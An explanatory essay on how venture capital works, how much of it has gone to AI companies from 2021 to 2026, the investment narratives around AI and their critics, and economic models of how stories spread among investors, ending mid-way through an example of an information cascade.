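# Venture capital and the stories that drive AI investment cycles

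## How venture capital works and how much of it goes to AI

Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in exchange for shares. Most of these companies make little or no profit when they receive the money, and some have no finished product, so their worth depends on what they might earn a decade later. Investors must judge how a technology will develop and which firms will profit from it, and the views that many of them share determine which companies get money and at what price. In the United States, AI companies have taken more than half of all venture money every year since 2024.

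### How a fund works

A venture fund is a partnership with a fixed life, usually ten years with an option to add one or two. The money comes from *limited partners*, mostly institutions such as pension funds, university endowments and government investment funds. The venture firm, as general partner, chooses which companies the fund backs, and the limited partners have no say. The *2026 Yearbook* (2026) of the National Venture Capital Association, the US industry's trade body, sets out the usual terms. The firm charges an annual fee of about 2% of the money that limited partners have promised, whatever the results, so it receives about $20 million a year from a $1 billion fund. It also keeps about 20% of the profits, normally once they pass an agreed minimum return.

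The firm calls for its limited partners' money in instalments over three to five years, and a limited partner that misses a call can forfeit its existing stake. Even a good fund shows a loss for its first few years, because fees and early write-offs come before the successes. Cash comes back mainly through an *exit*, when another company buys the startup, or the startup lists its shares on a stock market and the fund can sell. The wait is getting longer. The median time from first venture money to listing was a record 7.85 years for US companies that listed in 2025. The J. Paul Getty Trust, a limited partner that the yearbook quotes, still has money in funds that are 15 to 20 years old.

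Startups raise money in rounds, starting with a seed round and continuing with Series A, B, C and so on. Each round sets a new price for the company. The *pre-money valuation* is the company's price just before the new money goes in, and the *post-money valuation* is that price plus the new money. A fund that invests $10 million at a pre-money valuation of $40 million therefore owns a fifth of a $50 million company. Later rounds create new shares, which shrink the fund's stake. They also give investors a chance to stop funding a company that disappoints them.

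A headline valuation can overstate what a company is worth because it is calculated as if all shares carried the same rights. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to repayment before founders and employees receive anything. NVCA cites an estimate by the finance researchers Gornall and Strebulaev that post-money valuations overstate fair value by about 50% for this reason.

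### One small fund in numbers

Take a fund of $100 million. Fees of 2% a year for ten years use up $20 million and leave $80 million to invest. The firm puts $4 million into each of twenty startups at a pre-money valuation of $16 million, which was the US median for a seed round in 2025, and so buys 20% of each. Suppose that later rounds cut its stake in the survivors to 10%. The outcomes here are invented:

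| What happens | Startups | Invested | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails completely | 10 | $40M | $0 |
| Returns the money and no more | 6 | $24M | $24M |
| Returns three times the money | 3 | $12M | $36M |
| Sells for $2.4 billion | 1 | $4M | $240M |
| Whole fund | 20 | $80M | $300M |

The fund has made a profit of $200 million. Leaving the minimum return aside, the firm keeps $40 million of it, and the limited partners get $260 million for their $100 million. That is a good result but not an exceptional one. By their sixth year, funds that began investing between 2010 and 2016 had returned about twice the money paid in, counting the value of unsold shares, and the best tenth had returned more than 3.1 times, according to PitchBook figures cited by NVCA.

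One startup in twenty produced 80% of the proceeds. Investors call this pattern, in which a few investments produce most of a fund's profit, the *power law of returns*. If the firm had turned that startup down and put the $4 million into an eleventh failure, the fund would have missed out on $240 million and returned only $60 million. The limited partners would have lost $40 million, and the firm's share of profits would have been zero. Avoiding the failures would hardly have helped, because a bad investment can lose at most the $4 million put into it. Even if the firm had spotted the ten original failures in advance and left that $40 million in the bank, without the winner the fund would have returned exactly $100 million, and the firm's profit share would still have been zero.

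The same arithmetic gives a firm less reason to haggle over price. If the firm had paid double for the winner, and so ended with 5% of it, it would still have collected $120 million on a $4 million investment. A manager who believes that a startup is the next winner can therefore tolerate a high price. But nobody knows in advance which startup will win, and a firm that pays double for all twenty halves its proceeds to $150 million. Its limited partners end up with $140 million after ten years, or roughly 3.4% a year. PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor Q2 2026* (2026), a quarterly count of US deals that the trade body produces with the data company PitchBook, argues that even if AI succeeds, a small number of companies will earn most of the returns, and investors who funded a wide field at high prices will own many of the others.

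Real cases are more lopsided than the invented fund. In 1957 an early venture firm, the American Research and Development Corporation, put $70,000 into the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and eventually got back about $355 million. In the first half of 2026 PitchBook-NVCA counted 874 exits of US startups, worth $2.19 trillion in total. The stock-market listing of the rocket company SpaceX made up about $1.7 trillion of that.

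Managers also have to raise their next fund, often before the current one has paid out, and limited partners want to know whether those managers will get into the best deals. Nisha Dua, managing partner of BBG Ventures, called the fear of missing out "a weakness in this market" in an interview printed in the same report.

### Narrative, hype, investment cycle and bubble

People use these four words loosely, and arguments about AI investment often depend on which one is meant. A *narrative* is a story about how a technology will develop and who will profit, simple enough to retell. An example is "Software agents will do most office work, and the owners of the best models will collect the revenue." A narrative can be true. *Hype* means public claims for a technology that go beyond the evidence available at the time, though later evidence sometimes supports them.

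An *investment cycle* is a rise and later fall in the amount of money going to one kind of company. A *bubble* is a period when prices exceed what reasonable forecasts of future profits support, followed by a collapse. A cycle can happen without a bubble, for instance when interest rates rise and money leaves companies whose prices were sensible. A narrative about a technology can also be correct while prices are far too high. The Nasdaq index lost 78% of its value after the internet boom, but Amazon and Google went on to dominate the next era.

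AI investment has already been through one small cycle this decade. US venture investment in AI companies rose from $49.8 billion in 2020 to $121.2 billion in 2021, when interest rates were close to zero, then fell to $70.6 billion by 2023, the low point from which the present boom began.

### The money since 2023

PitchBook-NVCA give the totals for all US venture deals and for AI companies. The share and the remainder follow by arithmetic.

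| Year | All US deals | AI companies | AI share | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $358.6B | $121.2B | 34% | $237.4B |
| 2022 | $236.6B | $84.1B | 36% | $152.5B |
| 2023 | $166.2B | $70.6B | 42% | $95.6B |
| 2024 | $215.2B | $115.8B | 54% | $99.4B |
| 2025 | $319.2B | $209.0B | 65% | $110.2B |
| 2026, first half | $412.7B | $355.9B | 86% | $56.8B |

Between 2023 and 2025, yearly venture capital investment grew by $153 billion, and AI companies accounted for $138 billion of that growth. Investment in other startups stayed at around $100 billion a year and was still running at about that pace in early 2026. On these figures, the AI money came mostly on top of what other startups were getting, although those startups get less than half of what they got in 2021. Some of the stagnation may be due to relabelling, since a software company that adds an AI product can move from the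 non-AI total to the AI total.

Bigger rounds drove the jump in 2026. AI companies accounted for about 43% of US deals in both 2025 and the first half of 2026, but their share of the money rose from 65% to 86%. Rounds of $100 million or more took 87.5% of all the money in that half-year. Thousands of smaller deals shared the remaining 12.5%, down from 43.8% in 2024. By the end of September, the US total for the year had reached $515.8 billion and AI's share of it had slipped to 82.7%, according to NVCA. Subtracting the first-half figures implies that AI took about 70% of the money in the third quarter, though revisions to the earlier months make this a rough estimate.

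Startups worldwide raised $510 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the $440 billion they raised in all of 2025, according to data from Crunchbase, another company that tracks startup funding (Riley, 2026, *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are frontier labs, meaning companies that train the most capable general AI models. Together they raised 43% of the half-year's total.

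The total then fell from $305 billion in the first quarter to $205 billion in the second and $159 billion in the third, according to Crunchbase. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) reports that AI received $102 billion, or 64%, of the third-quarter money, down from more than 70% in the second quarter.

The quarterly totals depend heavily on a handful of deals, so this drop doesn't necessarily mean a downturn has started. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one round in the second quarter. Without that round, the second-quarter total is about $140 billion, which is less than the total for the third quarter, when the largest rounds were $5 billion each. AI funding outside the Anthropic round also rose, from roughly $80 billion to $102 billion. The number of companies that raised $1 billion or more rose from 14 in the first quarter to 16 in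 the second and a record 27 in the third. Those 27 took about a third of the quarter's money, compared with 53% for the 16 in the second quarter. Half of all the capital went to companies founded since 2022. Money seems to be spreading out a little within AI, but one quarter is limited evidence, and excluding the giant rounds is somewhat artificial when they make up so much of the boom.

Much of this money did not come from venture funds of the kind described above. US venture funds raised $67 billion in 2025, while US startups took in $320 billion. Part of the gap was money that funds had raised in earlier years, but NVCA estimates that between a quarter and a third of the money invested came from hedge funds, government investment funds, corporations and others, and is not formally classed as venture capital. These investors took part in about 30% of deals, which made up 83% of total deal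 value. They do not depend on a 20% share of profits or answer to limited partners on a ten-year schedule, and some of them sell computing power to the companies they invest in (circular financing). The incentives of a venture fund explain the behaviour of early investors in AI startups fairly well, but only partly explain the largest rounds.

### Why the counts disagree

The accounting firm KPMG also publishes a worldwide total, based on PitchBook's data, and it is always higher than Crunchbase's. For the second quarter of 2026, KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) gives $227.4 billion, compared with Crunchbase's $205 billion. For the third quarter, KPMG's total is $170.9 billion, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026), and Crunchbase's is $159 billion. The gap was wider in the first published totals for the third quarter of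 2025, which were $120 billion in KPMG's *Global VC investment remains strong* (2025) and $97 billion from Crunchbase, as reported in Reuters' *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* (2025).

Part of the difference comes from what counts as venture capital, which compilers can reasonably define differently. PitchBook includes share purchases by any outside investor, from a wealthy individual to a corporation, and rounds that mix shares with debt, but not pure loans. KPMG's list of large deals for the second quarter of 2026 even includes a $3 billion raise by TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, which few people would call a startup.

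Totals also change as they are revised. KPMG's worldwide total for the second quarter of 2025 was $112 billion in October 2025, $165 billion in *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026), and $127.5 billion three months later. Over those last three months, its figure for the first quarter of 2025 rose by $34 billion, so the most likely cause is that KPMG moved one very large deal, perhaps OpenAI's $40 billion round, from the second quarter to the first. Totals taken from the same database can also differ slightly. J.P. Morgan's *Innovation Economy Update* (2026) uses PitchBook data and gives a US total of $324 billion for 2025, while PitchBook-NVCA give $319.2 billion. A large round can also bring in less new money than its headline figure. According to PitchBook-NVCA, investors had promised $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion earlier.

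Differing definitions of AI distort the figures more. *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026), from the consultancy Bain, puts AI at 7% of worldwide venture funding in 2023, 15% in 2024 and a little over a quarter in 2025. Crunchbase first put it at 46% for the third quarter of 2025, then revised that to about 50%. Bain's commentary names robotics and autonomous vehicles alongside AI, which suggests that its AI category is narrow. PitchBook's is very broad, covering OpenAI and Anthropic but also the payments company Stripe, the betting exchange Polymarket and Rippling, which sells personnel software. All the money these companies raise counts as AI funding. The 86% also covers only the United States, where the most expensive labs are.

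AI's share of venture capital roughly doubled from 2023 to 2026 in PitchBook's series. Comparing Bain's 7% for 2023 with PitchBook's 86% for 2026 would instead give a twelvefold rise. Measured growth also depends on the definition used. From 2023 to 2025, AI's share grew by about half in PitchBook's count of US deals and more than tripled in Bain's global count.

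## The stories told to and by AI investors

Present profits cannot explain the prices investors paid for AI companies in 2026, so the buyers were relying on some account of the future. The same few accounts recur in venture firms' essays, founders' letters and *prospectuses*, the documents that companies must publish before they sell shares to the public. Six of the accounts favour investing and three are replies from sceptics. Each depends on something an observer could eventually measure.

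| Narrative | What an investor has to estimate | Who gains if investors believe it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing power reliably buys more capability | How much customers will pay for the gain from ten times the computing | Frontier labs, chipmakers, data-centre builders | A far larger model that customers do not prefer |
| AI will take a share of the world's wages | How much of a worker's pay a vendor can charge for the same work | Labs, startups that sell finished work | AI spending that stays inside software budgets |
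| A few winners will take most of the market | Market shares and margins in ten years | Today's leaders and their shareholders | Customers who switch freely, prices close to cost |
| General or superhuman AI is near | A date | Labs, makers of AI agents | Agents that stop managing longer tasks |
| A race with China makes delay dangerous | The length of the US lead and the cost of losing it | US labs, chip and defence companies | Chinese parity without the predicted harm |
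| Underinvesting is riskier than overinvesting | The loss from idle capacity against the loss from missing out | Chipmakers, cloud companies | Large write-offs of unused data centres |
| Models become interchangeable goods | The gap between the best model and a cheap one | Companies that buy models, makers of free ones | Leaders that keep high margins for years |
| Customers see no return | Savings or sales per dollar spent on AI | Investors betting on a fall | Customers who keep raising their spending |
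| Progress stalls | The pace of improvement | Investors betting on a fall, older software firms | Agents that keep managing longer tasks |

### More computing power, and general AI soon

A formula supports the belief in computing power. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as the computing power used to train it grows. The error is roughly proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computing, so ten times the computing cuts the error by about 11%. Several of these researchers later helped found Anthropic. In an interview quoted by Contrary Research, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the founders believed that models would improve with more computing and that "there's almost no end to this".

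The formula covers errors in predicting text, so an investor also has to assume that fewer errors make a model more useful, and that customers will pay more for the improvement than the extra computing power costs. Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 gives some of the best public evidence on the second assumption. Computing and infrastructure cost the company 1,056% of its revenue in 2023, 160% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese summary of the filing. The company made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026.

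TechSpot's *Anthropic files to go public* (2026) reports that revenue in that quarter rose 1,368% from a year earlier, while computing expenses rose 300%. TechSpot takes this to mean that Claude is rapidly getting cheaper to run. That may be right, but higher prices or a shift of computing from research to paying customers would produce the same pattern. Whether Anthropic made money depends on the measure. For the first half of 2026, Huxiu gives an operating loss of $693 million, or an operating profit of $1.6 billion after the company's own adjustments. These figures show that a lab can sell far more computing than before at a better margin, but not yet that it can make a steady profit.

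Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the same trend to make dated forecasts in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He assumed that computing power for the largest models and the efficiency of training methods would each grow about threefold a year, or tenfold combined. He concluded that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and he expected a trillion-dollar computing cluster by the end of the decade. Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the first forecast was close. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company telling investors that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and "increasingly perform" its research.

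In January 2026, partners at Sequoia Capital, one of the oldest Silicon Valley venture firms, wrote in the firm's *2026* that "AGI [artificial general intelligence] is here, now." They defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and admitted that the definition was imprecise. It is so loose that almost no observation could count against their claim.

Sequoia's forecasts are easier to check. It estimated that agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, could work reliably for about 30 minutes, and combined this with a finding by the evaluation nonprofit METR that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, going from 30 minutes to an eight-hour day takes four doublings, or 28 months, which gives the spring of 2028. Tasks a working year long take about twelve doublings, which gives 2033, and tasks a century long take between eighteen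 and nineteen, which gives late 2036. Sequoia's own dates are 2028, 2034 and 2037.

The 2028 forecast already looks too slow. By December 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A strict reader could say that they have not yet reached the milestone, because it requires them to finish such tasks reliably and METR's headline figure is the task length at which a model succeeds only half the time. The forecasts for later dates depend on extending the curve far beyond any task tested.

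Predictions that AI progress would stall have fared badly by comparison. In November 2025, a group of scientists publicly objected after European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated industry claims that AI would approach human reasoning within a year. *Why Tech Hype Is Rising* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) reports their argument that such statements were based on technology executives' financial needs rather than rigorous evidence. The scientists may have been right about the motive, and their complaint about evidence was fair in 2025, but the agents of 2026 have made claims of a general slowdown hard to defend.

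### A share of the world's wages

In August 2024, Alex Rampell, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that AI companies could compete for the money businesses spend on wages. In *Input Coffee, Output Code*, Rampell (2024) estimated that companies spend about $300 billion a year on business software and "many, many trillions" on white-collar workers. Older software helped clerks keep records, and vendors charged for each clerk who used it. An AI product could do the clerk's work, so the vendor could charge for that work. His favourite example is nursing. US nurses earn over $600 billion a year, but *How AI is Transforming Labor Markets* (Rampell, Strange and Haber, 2024) put the market for nurses' software at almost nothing. The argument helps startups in trades that never bought much software, because their potential market is far larger when measured by wages instead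 of software spending.

By 2026 companies preparing to list on the stock market were using the same reasoning. Such companies often estimate a *total addressable market*, the revenue they would earn if they captured every possible customer. SpaceX, which also develops AI, estimated its own at $28.5 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of world output. Fortune (2026) reported in May that AI accounted for $26.5 trillion of that, including $22.7 trillion for business applications. In August the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was likely to give investors a figure above $30 trillion, based on all the work that AI models could do. In *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*, Dina (2026) compares that figure with the $2.4 trillion in revenue that 191 listed US technology companies earned last year. Wall Street had considered Uber's $6 trillion estimate aggressive in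 2019.

These totals are probably far too high even as upper limits. If a company replaces a clerk who earns $100,000 with an AI service that costs $10,000, the company saves $90,000 and the vendor receives only $10,000 in revenue. Vendors could collect the whole wage bill only if AI cost as much as people, and then customers would have little reason to switch. Rampell himself describes startups that replace expensive services with cheap products. Serving such a market would also take enormous capital. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM* applies plausible market shares to each part of SpaceX's estimate and finds that the company would need several times the combined total of its listing proceeds and disclosed commitments.

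Actual revenue is still small on this scale. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes CNBC figures that put Anthropic's revenue at about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Four such quarters would come to about 0.2% of $30 trillion. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but that those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in that quarter. Believers see room for growth in that share, but it doesn't show whether the money came out of payrolls, as the wage-bill argument requires, or out of software budgets. To support the argument, companies would have to show that payroll fell, or grew more slowly, where their AI spending rose.

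In May 2026 David George, another Andreessen Horowitz partner, called the idea of an AI "job apocalypse" a "complete fantasy" (Fortune, 2026), arguing that the amount of work in an economy is not fixed. Rampell had also predicted new jobs, so both partners could be right, but only if much of AI's revenue comes from work that nobody does today. In that case, today's wage bill would be a poor measure of the market.

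### A few winners or interchangeable models

Investors who expect a few companies to win disagree about which ones, and the forecasts described here each put the profits where the forecaster already has money. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes "closing the loop", or using Claude to run experiments, produce training data and write code for its successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, calls this the core of the business plan and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals without it. If a better model speeds up work on the next one, a small lead could become permanent. SpaceX expects the owners of energy, chips and networks to win, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX IPO Filing Ties 93% of $28.5 Trillion Market to AI*. At a conference in April 2026, Sequoia's Pat Grady advised founders who build on the labs' models to start from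 the customer and exploit the gap between what models can do and what big companies have put to use, according to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026).

Sceptics reply that models will become interchangeable and competition will push their price down to the cost of running them. A Google researcher argued in a memo leaked in May 2023 that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over freely available models. Many investors briefly agreed with the sceptics in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that came close to the leading American ones.

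Anthropic's figures support both sides. By Huxiu's account of the prospectus, customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Computing costs were 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026, so the company took in about two dollars for each dollar of computing, which sellers of a true commodity cannot normally do. But 83% of its 2025 revenue came from usage charges, and many customers have made no long-term commitment. Quarterly revenue growth then fell from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to unpopular new Claude models and a strong rival from OpenAI, though he also mentions a seasonal dip. If customers do move that quickly, the market may have a few winners at any one time, but the winners may keep changing. Even a lasting winner would have to share its gains with companies like Amazon, Google and Microsoft,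 which run the online marketplaces that brought in nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue and also invest in the company, supply its computing and compete with it.

### China and the cost of waiting

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that whichever country first built AI far beyond human ability would gain a decisive military advantage, and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. An investor who accepts this expects the government to buy AI, help with power supplies and regulate lightly. But the argument is also awkward for shareholders, because Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge of the most advanced work by 2027 or 2028. He reasoned that no state would leave such a weapon to startups. Anthropic lists nationalisation among the risks in its prospectus.

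Events in 2026 have cast doubt on the belief that a race makes Washington a reliable supporter of AI companies. In February, President Trump announced that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company would not agree to allow all lawful uses, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. The race argument depends on how long the American lead is and how serious losing it would be, and these events don't settle either question.

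The claim that investing too little costs more than investing too much comes from companies with a lot of cash. In July 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that for his company the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than that of overinvesting. Building makes sense when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *W*, where *p* is the chance that demand arrives, *M* is the loss from missing it and *W* is the waste if the capacity stands idle. If missing the demand would cost five times as much as idle capacity, building makes sense when the chance of demand is above one in six.

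The calculation leaves out the risk of bankruptcy. Google can write off a data centre and stay in business, but building too much could bankrupt Anthropic. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, against computing commitments that readers of the prospectus estimated at $530 billion to $800 billion, depending on what they included. Anthropic can cancel some of these, such as a deal with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion that either side can end with 90 days' notice. Others require minimum payments whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity.

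In *四方激辩*, the Chinese commentator 老孙荐读 (2026) describes a softer version, told by Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Sam Altman of OpenAI, in which even a bubble would leave behind useful infrastructure. Although that might comfort society as a whole, it should not reassure the people whose money pays for the infrastructure.

### Customers who see no return

The sceptics' best-known figure is that 95% of companies get no measurable return from AI. 老孙荐读 credits it to Goldman Sachs, but it became famous through a 2025 report from MIT's Project NANDA, which drew on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of about 300 public projects. The sample was small, and the report looked for an effect on profits soon after the pilot projects. Some projects may also have had returns that nobody measured.

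Spending in 2026 suggests otherwise. Nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic $1 million or more a year, and about 250 pay at least $10 million. It is hard to believe that none of them gets a return, though a company that fears falling behind may keep paying for a while without one. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites a survey of 820 organisations in the first half of 2026, in which 55% named reliability as their main difficulty with generative AI and 63% gave AI a tenth or less of their technology budget. The claim of no return looks wrong for the heaviest users but remains open for the typical company. Whether customers pay enough to justify the industry's investment is a separate question.

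### What the tellers gain

A persuasive narrative can help a venture firm raise its next fund, win over founders who have a choice of investors, and find later buyers for the shares it holds. Andreessen Horowitz states under Rampell's essay that its posts are not aimed at investors. But in 2025 Rampell presented a version of the essay's argument, *Software is Eating Labor* (Rampell, 2025), at the firm's annual meeting for its limited partners, the investors in its funds.

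Sequoia's essay on AGI lists startups whose agents already "function as" lawyers, doctors and recruiters. Sequoia had invested in several of them, including the legal startup Harvey and the medical startup OpenEvidence. The firm also has to court founders. It turned down the chip startup Etched in 2023 and later mounted an "all-out charm offensive" to get into a new funding round, according to The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders*. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm devoted to AGI around the time he published his forecast.

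Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capital inherently depends on hype, because inflated expectations raise valuations and rising valuations attract more money. This fits a firm's need to keep raising new funds, but it fits less well with how the firm earns its share of profits. The firm collects that share only if somebody eventually pays a high price for a company it has backed, so it loses money if the narrative collapses before then.

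Sceptics have interests too. A fund that has bet on falling prices gains when others lose confidence, a large customer can bargain for a discount by saying that models are interchangeable, and consultants can sell help to companies that worry about poor returns. Readers who know who gains from a claim can decide which claims to check first, but some of the most self-interested forecasts of 2024 have proved more accurate than the disinterested ones.

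### Whether warnings of danger are advertising

Critics have long suspected that AI companies' warnings are a form of advertising, because a company that warns that its product might end civilisation also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Anthropic's prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words in the prospectus's section on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

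The length of Anthropic's risk disclosures proves little. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, so lawyers include everything they can think of. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words for its own disclosures. The tone is better evidence, and it counts against the charge that Anthropic plays up danger to sell shares. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic mentions extinction only briefly, treats misbehaving models as a fairly ordinary problem and tries to sound like a normal company. If danger sold shares, Anthropic would have reason to stress it in a document written for share buyers. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company says little about risks to people other than investors.

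The charge is more plausible for warnings that are also sales claims. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that flawed models could corrupt its research because models do so much of it, and elsewhere in the document it presents their large role as a competitive advantage. A warning of extinction also gives investors no financial reason to choose other investments over Anthropic's shares, even if they take the risk seriously, because all investments will be worthless if AI kills everyone.

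Many of the people who give such warnings have nothing to sell. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that "the world is in peril". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reported that another Anthropic researcher, Coxon, quit in September as the company's listing approached and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". He expected the usual suspicion and wrote that his resignation was "not a marketing stunt", according to The State of AI. Former employees may still own shares, but if so, raising a public alarm just before the listing put their own money at risk.

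Advertising may explain how a company words some of its warnings, but it can't explain why so many outsiders give the same warnings. A company's sacrifices are a better test of its sincerity than its statements, and on that test Anthropic's record is mixed. It accepted a damaging fight with the Pentagon when it could have dropped its limits on surveillance and weapons. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will slow its development of more powerful models only if the rest of the industry does too.

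## How a story spreads and changes what investors will pay

The people who tell these stories cannot control how far the stories spread. Economists have used a model of infectious disease to explain why some stories spread widely and others disappear. They have also shown why investors may copy one another even when their own research points to a different decision. Once a story has spread, small changes in belief can cause large changes in price. Economists disagree about whether the people who pay those prices are making a mistake.

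### A story as an epidemic

Shiller (2017), in *Narrative Economics*, applied a model that Kermack and McKendrick devised in 1927 for diseases. It divides a population into people who have not caught the story but could (S), people who believe it and are passing it on (I), and people who have lost interest and can no longer catch it or spread it (R). The number passing it on changes over time, *t*, at the rate

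dI/dt = cSI − rI

The contagion rate *c* is the chance that a given teller converts a given listener per unit of time, and S × I is the number of possible listener-teller pairs. The recovery rate *r* is the share of tellers who lose interest per unit of time. The right-hand side equals I × (cS − r), so the number of tellers grows only while cS exceeds *r*. Each conversion reduces S by one, so growth slows, stops when cS falls to *r*, and then reverses.

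At the start, the ratio cS/r is the number of people an early teller converts before losing interest. The equations give these results for a story that begins with a tiny group:

| Converts per early teller (cS/r) | Share who eventually catch the story | Largest share telling it at one time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18% | 0.4% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 6% |
| 2 | 80% | 15% |
| 3 | 94% | 30% |

In Shiller's model, a story's long-run reach depends only on the ratio of *c* to *r*. A story with a ratio of 1.5 is only about a third more contagious than one with a ratio of 1.1, but it reaches more than three times as many people, so it is very hard to predict which stories will spread. At a ratio of 2, a story starts to fade when half the population has still not caught it, even if nobody has disproved it. Falling enthusiasm for a story about AI is therefore weak evidence that the facts have changed, and the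 story's long-run reach is equally weak evidence that it was right.

Telling a story better can raise its contagion rate. Shiller's example is the Laffer curve, which illustrates the claim that tax rates above some level bring in less revenue. The economist Arthur Laffer reputedly drew it for White House officials in 1974, but few people noticed. In 1978 the journalist Jude Wanniski published the story that Laffer had sketched it on a napkin at a restaurant dinner. Laffer could not remember the dinner, but newspaper mentions of the curve climbed until 1981.

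Investors hear about investments from one another. In a survey that Robert Shiller and John Pound published in 1989, individual investors had talked to an average of 20 people about a typical investment, and only 23% had done any analysis of their own.

The model describes past epidemics better than it forecasts new ones, because nobody can measure *c* and *r* for a new story in advance. It also assumes that everybody mixes with everybody else, while venture investors are a small group in which a few well-known people have very large audiences. A more basic difficulty, which Shiller acknowledges, is that booms also produce optimistic stories, and he knew of no controlled experiment showing that stories cause booms.

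### Contagious optimism in company reports

In *The Macroeconomics of Narratives* (2024), the economists Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry tried to separate cause from effect by measuring optimism company by company. They collected the annual reports that publicly traded US companies filed from 1995 to 2018, about 101,000 in all. They counted each report's positive and negative words, using dictionaries designed for financial documents, and classed the report as optimistic if its balance of positive over negative was above the median.

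Companies with optimistic reports grew their workforces by about 3.6 percentage points more in a year than companies with pessimistic ones. The gap shrank to 2.5 to 3.1 points when the researchers compared companies with similar productivity and finances. Companies with optimistic reports also invested more.

The optimistic companies' productivity did not improve afterwards, their profitability fell and their shares had lower returns, which suggests that their managers had not simply foreseen good times. The managers' sales forecasts were also more likely to turn out too high. Flynn and Sastry also looked at companies whose chief executive had died, fallen ill or retired voluntarily, since such a change can alter a company's tone for reasons unrelated to its prospects. They found an effect on hiring of about the same size.

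Optimism also spread from company to company. When the share of optimistic companies rose by 10 percentage points, a company's chance of being optimistic the following year rose by about 2.9 points. That estimate rests on only about two decades of national ups and downs, and it becomes less certain once the researchers allow for economic growth before and after. The evidence within industries is firmer, because there are many more cases to compare, and it shows an effect of similar size. Flynn and Sastry (2025) report in *How Animal Spirits Affect the Economy*, a magazine summary of the research, that when one company starts promoting AI's power to transform business, its competitors tend to follow. Narratives that begin at large companies are especially influential.

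The researchers also estimated when a narrative could take over completely, which requires the combined strength of three forces to exceed one: companies' attachment to last year's mood, the influence of other companies, and the feedback from a growing economy. The total for general optimism is about 0.56, so the national mood drifts back towards its average. The totals for several narrower narratives are close to or above one. On this evidence, a story about a particular technology can boom and collapse while general confidence hardly changes.

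Flynn and Sastry estimate that falling optimism accounted for 32% of the output lost in the US recession of the early 2000s and 18% in that of 2007 to 2009. These figures depend on their model of the whole economy and are much less certain than the findings about individual companies. The data also end before the present AI boom and cover managers of listed companies, not venture investors. But the data do show that companies hire and invest based on optimism that their later results do not justify.

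### Investors who copy one another

An investor can join a boom without being persuaded by the story. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* how this happens even when everybody reasons correctly. In an *information cascade*, people sensibly ignore their own information and copy those who decided before them.

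Suppose investors decide one after another whether to back a startup. Each has done private research that is right 60% of the time. They can see who has invested so far, but not what the others' research showed.

1. The first investor follows her own research, which is favourable, and invests.
2. The second infers that her research was favourable. If his is too, he invests. If it is unfavourable, the two findings cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he invests.
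3. The third sees two investments. The first investor's research was certainly favourable and the second's probably was, so together they outweigh a single unfavourable finding of her own. She invests whatever her research shows.
4. The fourth learns nothing from the third's decision and is in the same position as she was. He invests too, and so does everyone after him.

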